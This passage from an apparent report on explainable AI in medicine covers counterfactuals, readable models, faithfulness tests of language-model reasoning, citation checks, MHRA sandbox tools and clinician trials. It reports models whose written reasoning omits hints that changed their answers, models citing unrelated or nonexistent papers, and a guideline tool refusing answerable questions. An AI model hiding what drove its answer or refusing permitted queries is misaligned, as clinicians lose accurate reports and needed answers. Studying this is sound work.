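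Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to a patient's measurements that would change the result. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the developer compares measurements in different units. Suppose an alert fires when a score reaches 60, and the score is 8 times the lactate plus the amount by which systolic pressure is below 120. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 84 scores 32 + 36 = 68. The alert would stop if her lactate fell to 2.9 or her pressure rose to 93.

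One way to compare these changes is to divide each by how much the measurement typically varies between patients. If lactate varies by 2 and pressure by 20, the scaled changes are 0.55 and 0.45, so the software reports the pressure change because it is smaller. If lactate varies by 3, as it might in intensive care, its scaled change is 0.37, and the software reports the lactate change instead.

Some counterfactuals are medically impossible. A program without restrictions might report that a 78-year-old would be at low risk if she were 60, or change her blood count without changing any related result. Developers can forbid such changes, but someone has to list them. Other counterfactuals describe changes that are possible but don't address the cause of the risk. A doctor can raise the blood pressure to 93 with vasopressors, which will stop the alert but leave the infection untreated.

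Counterfactuals have a safety advantage over most heat maps because they can accompany a negative result. A message such as "This patient would have triggered an alert if her temperature were 0.2 degrees higher" might prompt a nurse to measure it again. The hospital would have to limit such messages to patients just below the alert threshold, or they would add to alert fatigue.

For images, the software has to edit the picture. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses such edits to test heat maps. Its developers alter the area that an expert marked on an X-ray and keep the case only if the model's answer changes, which shows that the area affected the answer. If the program also alters something nearby, nobody can tell which change affected the answer.

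### Similar past cases

Software can explain a prediction by showing similar past cases, which feels natural to doctors because they often reason from earlier patients. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software searches the hospital's archive for the images with the closest lists. A dermatologist might see the new mole beside ten from the archive and learn that biopsies had found melanoma in seven. Those biopsy results are evidence from outside the model, which a heat map doesn't provide.

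But the matches depend on the network's measure of similarity, which may pair two moles because the same camera photographed them. If the archive contains few patients with dark skin, the closest match for such a patient may not be close. The software should therefore show how close the matches are and say when there are no close ones. It should also show the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis, since a selection that includes only melanomas will always seem to support a diagnosis of melanoma.

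Some systems create the examples instead of retrieving them. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, adapted a program called ABELE that works as follows:

1. It compresses the photograph into 256 numbers.
2. It varies those numbers to produce a set of similar artificial images, and discards unrealistic ones.
3. The original classifier labels each artificial image.
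4. The program fits a small decision tree to those labels and uses it to choose examples with the same label as the photograph and counterexamples with a different one.

In one case, the screen shows a mole that the classifier labelled melanoma, four artificial melanomas, and a similar artificial image that the classifier labelled as a harmless growth. Comparing the mole with the last image could help a dermatologist see what led to the melanoma label. The four artificial melanomas are much weaker evidence, because the same classifier labelled them and no patient ever had them. If the classifier is wrong about the mole, it may be wrong about all four in the same way. The artificial images were also least accurate for the rarest conditions, which dermatologists have the least experience with.

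### Named clinical concepts

Concept-based explanations are meant to show why a model made a prediction, using terms that clinicians already know. Chanda and colleagues asked 14 dermatologists to label the recognised signs of melanoma and of harmless moles in 3,611 images, then trained a network to detect each sign. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs, and it shows the dermatologist the name of each one with an outline around it.

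She can check this explanation directly. If the screen names a sign that she can't see inside the outline, she has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. The rule also makes the effect of a mistake easy to predict. A mole with one real melanoma sign will be diagnosed as melanoma if the system falsely detects one more, and a melanoma with two signs will be diagnosed as a harmless mole if the system misses one.

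The final rule is readable, but the network that detects each sign is not. It may have learned to detect a sign from something that often appears beside it, such as an ink mark, so knowing where the network detected a sign still does not explain why.

Experts disagree about the signs, too. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the signs that two dermatologists chose for the same image scored 0.28 on average. The system matched the dermatologists about as well as they matched each other, scoring 0.27. A dermatologist will therefore often disagree with the signs the system names even when its diagnosis is right, so disagreement is only a weak warning that the diagnosis is wrong.

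### Readable models and the asthma patients

A readable model is its own explanation. The simplest readable models are scoring systems such as CURB-65, which doctors use for pneumonia. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor can add up the points at the bedside and see at once if someone has entered the wrong age.

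An additive model is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the values:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(lactate) + …

A standard formula converts the score into a probability. The curves can bend, so risk might stay level until 60 and then climb steeply. Anyone can plot the curves and see what the model does with every possible value. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of measurements, which a developer can draw as coloured grids.

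The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a simpler system trained on the same data produced rules in plain language, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the data was real. Because pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, hospitals often admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below the average. The models' training data included the good outcomes but not the reason for them. If a hospital had used such a prediction to send asthma patients home, they would have missed the treatment that made them low-risk. The team decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and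 might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

Accuracy tests would not have revealed this problem, because asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk scored well. Doctors found the error because they could read the rule and knew that asthma was not a sound medical reason to send someone home.

In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia data and found the asthma pattern again, this time as a term they could correct. They advised against deleting asthma before training, because the model could then learn the same pattern from something related, such as an inhaler prescription. It is safer to keep asthma in the data, so that its term captures the effect, and then change that term by hand.

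A readable model protects patients only if someone with medical knowledge reads it, and few clinicians will study 50 curves. The asthma rule was easy to question because it was so strange. A term that slightly overstates the risk from high blood pressure would probably go unnoticed.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. She reasoned that an added explanation cannot match the model in every case, because one that did would be equivalent to the model and make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that is right for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor does not know which group a given patient is in. She also argued that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, a readable model can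 usually be as accurate as an opaque one, and that people who can see a model's mistakes can fix them.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same logical point about faithfulness in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. The point is convincing against any explanation meant to replace the model. But an explanation can be exact about something narrower, as the Shapley values are in the lactate example, though this may not help the doctor catch an error.

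The claim about accuracy is fairly well supported for health records. Caruana's additive model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a common opaque method. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The datasets came from many fields, so the result does not establish whether the same is true at any particular hospital.

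Opaque models are improving, though. Also in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. It clearly outperformed the leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, a common size for hospital datasets. If additive models only match the older methods, a readable model may now be less accurate than TabPFN on small datasets, though the two still need to be compared directly on clinical data.

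For raw images, the claim is much weaker. No doctor can read a formula with a term for the brightness of every pixel, so the image must first be turned into meaningful features, usually by an opaque network. Chanda and colleagues' melanoma system is a partial exception. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier. But with fewer than 200 test images, each figure could be off by more than five percentage points, so the system could still be less accurate than the ordinary classifier. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that models designed to be readable often perform worse.

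Afroogh and colleagues similarly attribute much of modern AI's success to internal representations that nobody can interpret. This reasonably describes image and language models, but it includes no measured comparison for a sepsis score.

A hospital can choose between a readable model and a more accurate one for its own tool by training both and counting the patients affected. In the earlier sepsis example, an alert flagged 80% of 500 cases a year. Suppose a readable version flags 78% with the same number of false alarms. It would miss 10 more cases a year, and at the same recognition rates as before, staff would recognise four more cases late. The hospital can weigh those four patients against any errors doctors find when they read the model. The readable version is probably safer if they find another error like the asthma rule, but the case for the more accurate model is stronger if they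 find none.

### Choosing a method

The choice should start from the error that the clinician has to catch.

| What the user needs | Method | What to check first | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist needs to find the suspicious area quickly | Heat map | Covering the coloured area changes the score, and the map is fine enough for the smallest important finding | Why the area mattered, or whether the finding is real |
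| A doctor needs to know which measurements raised a score | Shapley values or another feature score | The screen names the comparison group, and the method gives no credit to measurements the model ignores | Which measurement to treat |
| A nurse needs to know whether a result was a close call | Counterfactual | The software rules out impossible changes | What would happen to the patient if someone made the change |
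| A dermatologist wants to compare a mole with confirmed diagnoses | Similar past cases | The cases are real, close to the new one and not limited to one diagnosis | Whether the model used the features that look alike to her |
| A specialist wants to check the signs behind a diagnosis | Named concepts | The developers have measured how often the system detects each sign correctly | What the network used to detect each sign |
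| A safety officer needs to find dangerous patterns before release | Additive model or scoring system | Clinicians have read every term, and the hospital knows the cost in missed cases | Whether a pattern is causal |

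## Judging explanations written by language models

Heat maps and Shapley values come from a calculation that someone runs on a model, whereas a language model writes its own explanation by the same process that produced its answer. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each to follow plausibly from the text so far. When a doctor asks why the model recommended a drug, it has no record of its earlier calculation, so it generates the kind of text that usually follows such a question. The reason it gives may be true, and may even be what drove the recommendation, but this process doesn't guarantee either.

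A language model that diagnoses sepsis in a woman who is actually bleeding will explain that diagnosis as fluently as a correct one. Doctors often spot a colleague's weak argument because it sounds weak, but they can't use that clue to judge a model's explanation.

### Three kinds of generated explanation

Some assistants give an answer first and then a rationale. When the model writes the rationale, it is continuing text that already contains the answer, so the rationale tends to support that answer. A clinician can check each stated fact against the patient's record. This will catch an invented lactate result, but it will not show whether a real result influenced the answer. A tester can also replace the answer with a different one and let the model continue. If the model justifies "pulmonary embolism" as convincingly as it justified "sepsis", its rationales are weak evidence of which diagnosis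 is right.

Reasoning models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates its answer from these steps, so they can influence it. A clinician can look for the first step that is false or does not follow from the one before. A tester can delete or corrupt a step and see whether the answer changes. However, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide the full reasoning and show a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model. The clinician may then be checking steps that the reasoning model never wrote.

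Some assistants cite sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches guidelines or the patient's record and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The clinician can open the source and compare it with the claim without knowing how the model works. A good citation shows that there is evidence for the claim, but the model may not have relied on that evidence.

### Testing a stated reason

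To test whether a reason is faithful, a tester changes the input and checks whether the answer and the reason change together. For example, a 54-year-old woman has mild pneumonia and a severe penicillin allergy. An assistant recommends doxycycline instead of amoxicillin, the usual first choice in England, "because she is allergic to penicillin". The recommendation is medically sound. To find out whether the model used the allergy to reach it, the tester removes every mention of the allergy and asks again.

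| New recommendation | New reason | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | It is the first choice for mild pneumonia | The allergy affected the answer, as the model had claimed |
| Amoxicillin | It is safe with her penicillin allergy | The answer followed the record but the reason did not |
| Doxycycline | She is allergic to penicillin | The model is inventing an allergy |
| Doxycycline | It covers a wider range of bacteria | The model would have recommended doxycycline anyway, so its first reason was incomplete at best |

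The tester should also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the woman's arrival from Tuesday to Thursday. Another useful test is to plant a hint, such as a note that her GP favours doxycycline. If the recommendation then changes from amoxicillin to doxycycline but the model's explanation never mentions the GP, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

Each version needs several runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant recommends doxycycline in 19 of 20 runs with the allergy and 18 of 20 without it, the allergy made little difference. Such a model recommends doxycycline to almost everyone and was right about this woman by luck. It would probably give the same advice, with an equally sensible reason, to a pregnant patient, for whom doctors normally avoid doxycycline.

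An unchanged answer can also be correct. If the X-ray, the fever and the cough all point to pneumonia, removing the fever should not change the diagnosis. Clinicians therefore need to decide beforehand which edits should change the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes MamaBench, a benchmark built this way. Each pair of cases differs in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. The benchmark covers only one specialty.

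Testers can also ask the model what would change its recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats answering this question as a separate ability. A model could truthfully cite the allergy and still fail to say which finding would make a different antibiotic the better choice.

### What the medical tests found

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about the acute form and gave the same answer.

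Researchers changed a patient's age or sex, reversed the severity of a condition or negated a finding. Among the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning left out the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

Most of the unchanged answers were acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a reader of the reasoning cannot tell whether the model took the edit into account and correctly kept its answer, or missed the edit.

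Two further tests suggest that the answers seldom depended on the written steps. Deleting, reordering or corrupting steps had almost no effect on the typical model's accuracy, and nine models did about as well when asked to answer without reasoning. Checking the steps for mistakes therefore does not show a clinician whether the answer is right.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). The paper attributes this gap to shortcuts that the models later justify in clinical language, but part of it may arise simply because easy cases often contain several clues that are each enough to answer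 the question.

The 23.3% figure is also less precise than it looks. In the paper's example of a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome. The researchers counted this as a real cause because removing it changed the answer, yet the syndrome does not appear in the case as printed. The same model also changed its answer when given one of three rewordings meant to keep every clinical detail. Some of the apparent causes may therefore be random variation between runs.

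*A rubric landscape* summarises a smaller study in which Afolabi and colleagues removed individual reasoning steps. They found that only about 10% of the steps affected the answer, and that removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it worsened it.

All three studies used multiple-choice questions, and many of the models were small or are now old. Written steps may matter more when a problem is too hard to answer directly. Bolla and colleagues found that the cited concepts mattered more on hard questions, but they had only 23 such questions.

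The better-known evidence on large reasoning models comes from outside medicine. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to general questions. When the models used a hint, they mentioned it in their reasoning only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better. A suspected diagnosis in a referral letter is a similar hint. If an AI assistant repeats that diagnosis but cites only the symptoms as its reasons, the doctor may mistake the referrer's opinion for an independent second opinion.

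*Position* (2026) proposes training models to do better on such tests. A hospital would need to test a model trained this way with different edits, in case it had only learned to handle the kind used in training.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A clinician needs a different check for each kind of bad citation:

1. The source does not exist. She can look up its title or identification number.
2. The source exists but does not support the claim. She has to compare every detail of the claim with the passage.
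3. The source is out of date. She can check its date and look for a newer version.
4. The source does not fit this patient. She has to compare the patient with the people the source covers.

Checking that a cited paper exists catches few bad citations. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. They told three of the models to cite a PubMed number, which identifies a published paper, for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 different numbers from memory. Of these, 5.9% did not exist, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and 15.3% belonged to relevant papers. The other two models did slightly worse. A doctor who only checked whether each paper existed would have accepted 94% of Opus's citations. "Relevant" meant only that the paper was about a neuromuscular disease, so the share that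 supported the claim may have been lower.

Models do much better when given the source text, but their quotations often support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models passages from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them to support each claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

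In one example, Opus wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to prevent pre-eclampsia. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week starting point. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of the gaps were therefore due to poor documentation rather than invention. But a doctor who reads only the quote cannot tell whether the unsupported part of a claim is poorly documented or invented, and could easily mistake a partly relevant quote for proof.

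None of these studies measured how often medical citations are out of date. Zhang and colleagues warn of the problem, and it could arise in their own collection, which includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease that discusses cholesterol and a 2026 guideline devoted to cholesterol. A model could quote the older cholesterol advice accurately even if the newer guideline has replaced it. MHRA reports that participants in its explainability workshop wanted the screen to show when a guideline had changed.

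There is also little evidence on whether citations fit the patient. Across the 14 models, 115 of 7,049 quoted claims (1.6%) applied a recommendation to a wider group than the quote did, for example by extending advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Because the questions were synthetic, this rate does not show how often a citation would fail to fit a real patient, such as the 78-year-old man whose cited chemotherapy trial had enrolled nobody over 75.

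Software can do some of the checking. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether an article supports a claim. Its judgments matched the reference labels about 73% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-5's, although some of the labels were doubtful. That is accurate enough to choose which citations a person should review first, but not to approve citations without review. The model also found citations in published clinical guidelines that did not support the claims they were cited for, so a tool that retrieves the right guideline can still repeat its mistakes.

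Models also offer little protection against a bad source. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped the treatment in medical evidence for a different one, models largely answered as if the substitute were valid. Reasoning models were no more sensitive to the swap. Someone at the hospital or the manufacturer therefore has to control what goes into the library.

### OncoFlow and a misread pathology report

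OncoFlow, the cancer treatment recommender from the MHRA's sandbox, uses all three kinds of explanation. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* (October 2025) describes how the developers tested OncoFlow on breast cancer. They had 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from Barts Health NHS Trust in London, and used most of them for training.

The first stage extracts facts from the reports. A program with hand-written rules handled dates and numbers adequately but did poorly on complex findings in varied formats, while the best language model configuration reached up to 90% accuracy. If that figure applied to each fact separately, and the errors were independent, all ten facts about a patient would be right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Errors probably cluster in difficult reports, so more than 35% of patients would have an error-free summary.

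The second stage retrieves guideline passages and matches treatments to the extracted facts. It found the relevant British and European guidelines 92% of the time and the right drug protocols 100% of the time. The hallucination rate was 3.4%, and the tool tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

The cancer team sees an explanation in layers, which include a summary, the proposed treatments, the steps, guideline passages, and charts of which facts mattered most. Every layer after the summary relies on the extracted facts, so an extraction error can affect all those layers.

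Some breast cancers produce too much of a protein called HER2, which drugs such as trastuzumab target. A pathology report might read "HER2 2+, gene test negative", meaning that the first test was borderline and the second ruled the target out. If a language model takes "2+" to mean positive, it may summarize the cancer as HER2-positive, reason logically from there to trastuzumab, and cite a genuine guideline passage. The patient could then get a drug that won't help her and can damage her heart.

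| Extraction error | What the team sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A negative HER2 result becomes positive | A consistent plan with a genuine guideline passage | The original sentence beside the extracted fact |
| The summary omits a scan that found cancer in the liver | A plan that aims for a cure | A list of the reports the software read, and of those it could not find |
| An age of 78 becomes 18 | A patient who obviously does not match | A glance at the summary |

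The charts showed that HER2 status and spread to distant organs influenced the output most, so a busy team should compare those two facts with the original reports first, even if it has no time to check the others.

The developers also had the model explain its steps, which MHRA says improved transparency and made possible errors easier to trace. The case study does not report an edit test of those steps. A tester could easily run one on OncoFlow by changing the HER2 result in the report and checking that the summary, the treatment and the written reasoning all change with it.

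In a survey of 16 clinicians, three-quarters called understanding the AI's reasoning "extremely important", and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without it. But the survey measured preferences, so it cannot show whether any of the clinicians would have noticed the HER2 error.

### Hallucinations and omissions

Another language-model product in the sandbox, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers doctors' questions using NICE guidelines and a British drug reference. In February 2025, doctors tested it against ChatGPT-4o without knowing which system they were using. Reviewers found no hallucinations in 436 SmartGuideline answers and 23 in 436 ChatGPT answers (5.3%). By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's result is compatible with a true hallucination rate as high as about 0.7%.

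Twelve of ChatGPT's 23 included what the report calls faithfulness hallucinations, statements that are correct but that the source material does not support. Such statements matter because they show that the model has fallen back on general knowledge that nobody has validated for medical use, and the next one may be false. The MHRA reports that participants in its hallucination workshop, held that same month, considered these hallucinations especially hard to identify.

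Strict safeguards made SmartGuideline refuse some questions it could have answered, 8.5% of the time in the first version and 1.1% in the second. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

The pilot report gave these refusals the lowest severity score, because a doctor who receives no answer has nothing wrong to act on. Workshop participants argued that omissions can be as harmful as hallucinations, especially if the clinician does not know something is missing. The two views fit different cases, since a visible refusal sends the doctor to the guideline, which takes some time, while an answer that gives the right dose but leaves out a dangerous interaction looks complete. The SmartGuideline test counted only refusals and failures to respond as omissions, so its 1.1% omission rate does not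 cover incomplete answers like this.

Workshop participants also questioned relying on human review as the main control. They said that even experienced reviewers may miss hallucinations, and that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect them. ISO's new machine-learning guidance does not fill that gap because it excludes language models. Participants suggested keeping autonomous language models out of uses where errors could be severe, and allowing supervised use for tasks such as summarising records.

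They also thought that risk increases when many people use the output at a meeting, as a cancer team would with OncoFlow. A dozen specialists might see the wrong HER2 result, and each could assume that the pathologist had checked it.

### Whether visible reasoning invites deference

Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking a model for its reasons, and would limit visible reasoning in high-stakes settings. They think such reasoning should not count as an explanation until studies show that it is faithful and helps users reject wrong answers. They worry that readers credit the system with understanding because step-by-step text resembles human thought. Many people also overestimate how objective and capable machines are. Together, these beliefs can lead a doctor to substitute the explanation for her own judgement instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence. In an earlier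 study of AI explanations, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

The paper presents no new experiment, and it does not claim that visible reasoning always increases deference. It cites a dermatology experiment in which experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Its evidence that people rarely check sources comes from Google's search summaries. Fewer than 1% of users click through to a source, but doctors deciding on chemotherapy may be more careful.

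The main reply is that a doctor may also defer to a bare answer, which gives her even less to check. Participants in the hallucination workshop thought that clinicians would use models more responsibly if the models showed their sources and flagged uncertainty. Xu and colleagues add that reasoning may help a reader check an answer even if the model did not rely on that reasoning to reach it. If a step reads "no blood count since the operation", the doctor can confirm this and order the test, whether or not the step influenced the model.

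This reply holds only for statements that someone can check without the model. Nothing in the patient's record could disprove "I considered bleeding but judged it less likely", even though it sounds thoughtful. To keep the benefit with less of the danger, developers should remove such sentences and keep the dated results, the missing tests and the quotations.

The check also has to be quick. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that tracing a single vague reference such as "Wolfe et al., 2016" takes two to five minutes, so ten could take a doctor up to 50 minutes. She can read a quote beside the claim in seconds, but it will mislead her if it supports only part of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that their quotes had to support every point, support improved for most models, though many claims still said more than their quotes supported.

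## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A heat map, a list of measurements or a supporting quote protects patients only if it helps clinicians make better decisions. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

### What a sound test includes

Participants should be the people who will use the tool, with roughly the time and information they have on an ordinary shift. Many studies instead use written cases on a website. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a more realistic set-up. Physicians entered a simulated intensive care unit, reviewed the data on six patients with sepsis and examined a mannequin. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked what fluids and vasopressors to give over the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe, and in a pilot, other doctors had largely agreed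 on which ones.

A test of explanations is of little use for safety unless some of the AI's advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. Anything that makes people agree with the AI will raise accuracy when all its advice is correct, so the study's results cannot be used to distinguish useful explanations from merely persuasive ones.

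Researchers also need to compare three groups of clinicians: those with no AI, those with the AI's output alone, and those with the output and its explanation. Without the second group, they would attribute the output's effect to the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within a single decision by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages. This requires fewer participants, but it gives them more time to think before their final answer, which could itself change that answer.

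A fourth arm could receive a sham explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation and their contributions, then showed the result to doctors without telling them. If doctors do as well with the shuffled explanation as with the real one, the real one's content is not what helps them. The researchers tried this in only 10 cases, so the test is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence.

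The hardest requirement is to include enough wrong outputs. The scan reader in Geneva was wrong about 154 of 2,153 scans, or 7%, so a test with 24 ordinary scans would contain fewer than two errors on average. If an explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that residents follow from 40% to 55%, researchers need about 170 decisions on wrong outputs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If each resident reads six scans with wrong outputs, that takes 29 residents per arm, or perhaps 43 after allowing for the tendency of each resident's decisions to be similar. Few hospitals have that many residents, so manufacturers or groups of hospitals will usually have to run the test.

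Researchers normally add extra errors to the AI's outputs to keep the test short. But a resident who notices that every fourth output is wrong will check more carefully than she would at work, so the test may make the explanation look safer than it is.

### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Tests of explanations should mainly measure how often clinicians follow the AI when it is right and how often they override it when it is wrong. Ratings of trust cannot replace either measure. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped,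 two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies with a negative result, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

An invented example shows why the two rates have to stay separate. Suppose clinicians make 2,000 yes-or-no decisions with an AI tool that is right in 1,700 cases. An explanation raises the share of right outputs they follow from 80% to 90%, but it also raises the share of wrong outputs they follow from 40% to 55%.

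| | Output only | Output and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a right output | 1,360 | 1,530 | +170 |
| Override a right output | 340 | 170 | −170 |
| Follow a wrong output | 120 | 165 | +45 |
| Override a wrong output | 180 | 135 | −45 |
| Correct decisions | 1,540 (77%) | 1,665 (83%) | +125 |

Accuracy rises by six percentage points, but whether patients are safer depends on how much harm or benefit each kind of decision brings. The explanation leads to 170 more good acceptances and 45 more bad ones. If the harm from a bad acceptance is more than 3.8 times the benefit of a good one (170 divided by 45), the explanation has increased the risk.

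For a choice between two similar antibiotics, the harm from a wrong output and the benefit from a right one may be about equal, and the explanation is then worth having. It is not worth having if a right output gets a patient treated half an hour sooner but a wrong one sends a patient home with a bleed, because the harm is then far more than 3.8 times the benefit.

The break-even ratio also depends on the tool's accuracy. If the AI were right in only 1,400 of the 2,000 cases and clinicians reacted in the same way, the explanation would add 140 good acceptances and 90 bad ones, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. A hospital where the tool performs worse than in the manufacturer's tests cannot assume the explanation still helps.

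These estimates are also uncertain. Even with 2,000 cases in each arm, chance alone means the true number of extra bad acceptances could be anywhere from about 20 to 70, and the ratio from about 2.5 to 8, so a hospital should not rely on a close result.

The chance that a clinician follows a wrong output, which is the middle term in the formula for harm, rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The hazard log should therefore list a higher risk from wrong outputs with the explanation than without it, even though accuracy improved.

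### A randomised study of 457 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, before her team's experiment on withheld predictions. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of respiratory failure, as in the later experiment, and used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

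The researchers first measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI on two cases. They then randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see the predictions with heat maps on the X-rays. Each clinician saw six cases with predictions. In three, the predictions came from a standard model, which was reasonably accurate. In the other three, they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

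The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. If explanations expose bad reasoning, this one should have, because a clinician who understood the map could see that the model relied on irrelevant features.

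Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model improved them. If a tool without heat maps behaved like the biased models for one patient in five and like the standard model for the rest, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

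With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heat maps might therefore still help against bias, but even the most favourable end of that range would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI. The paper concludes that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI" (quoted in Physician's Weekly, 2023).

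That conclusion may be too pessimistic for a well-prepared hospital. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who does not know that a model can rely on a patient's age has little reason to wonder why a heat map covers the bones. Training might help, and so might a sentence describing the problem. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

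The participants also worked from written cases and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. Contact with a real patient might have helped them resist the biased models, although a busy ward could just as well make them check less. The Hospitalist reports that the main outcome was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. That figure combines the two rates, so it does not show how many correct predictions the clinicians rejected.

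### Skin images: lay people and primary care doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, compared several kinds of explanation in a larger set of experiments, reported in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI always classified 10 of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

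People were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, depended on the display and on whether the AI was right:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

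Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The generated text did best overall because the AI was correct on about five in six images. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, the text would do worse than the prediction alone.

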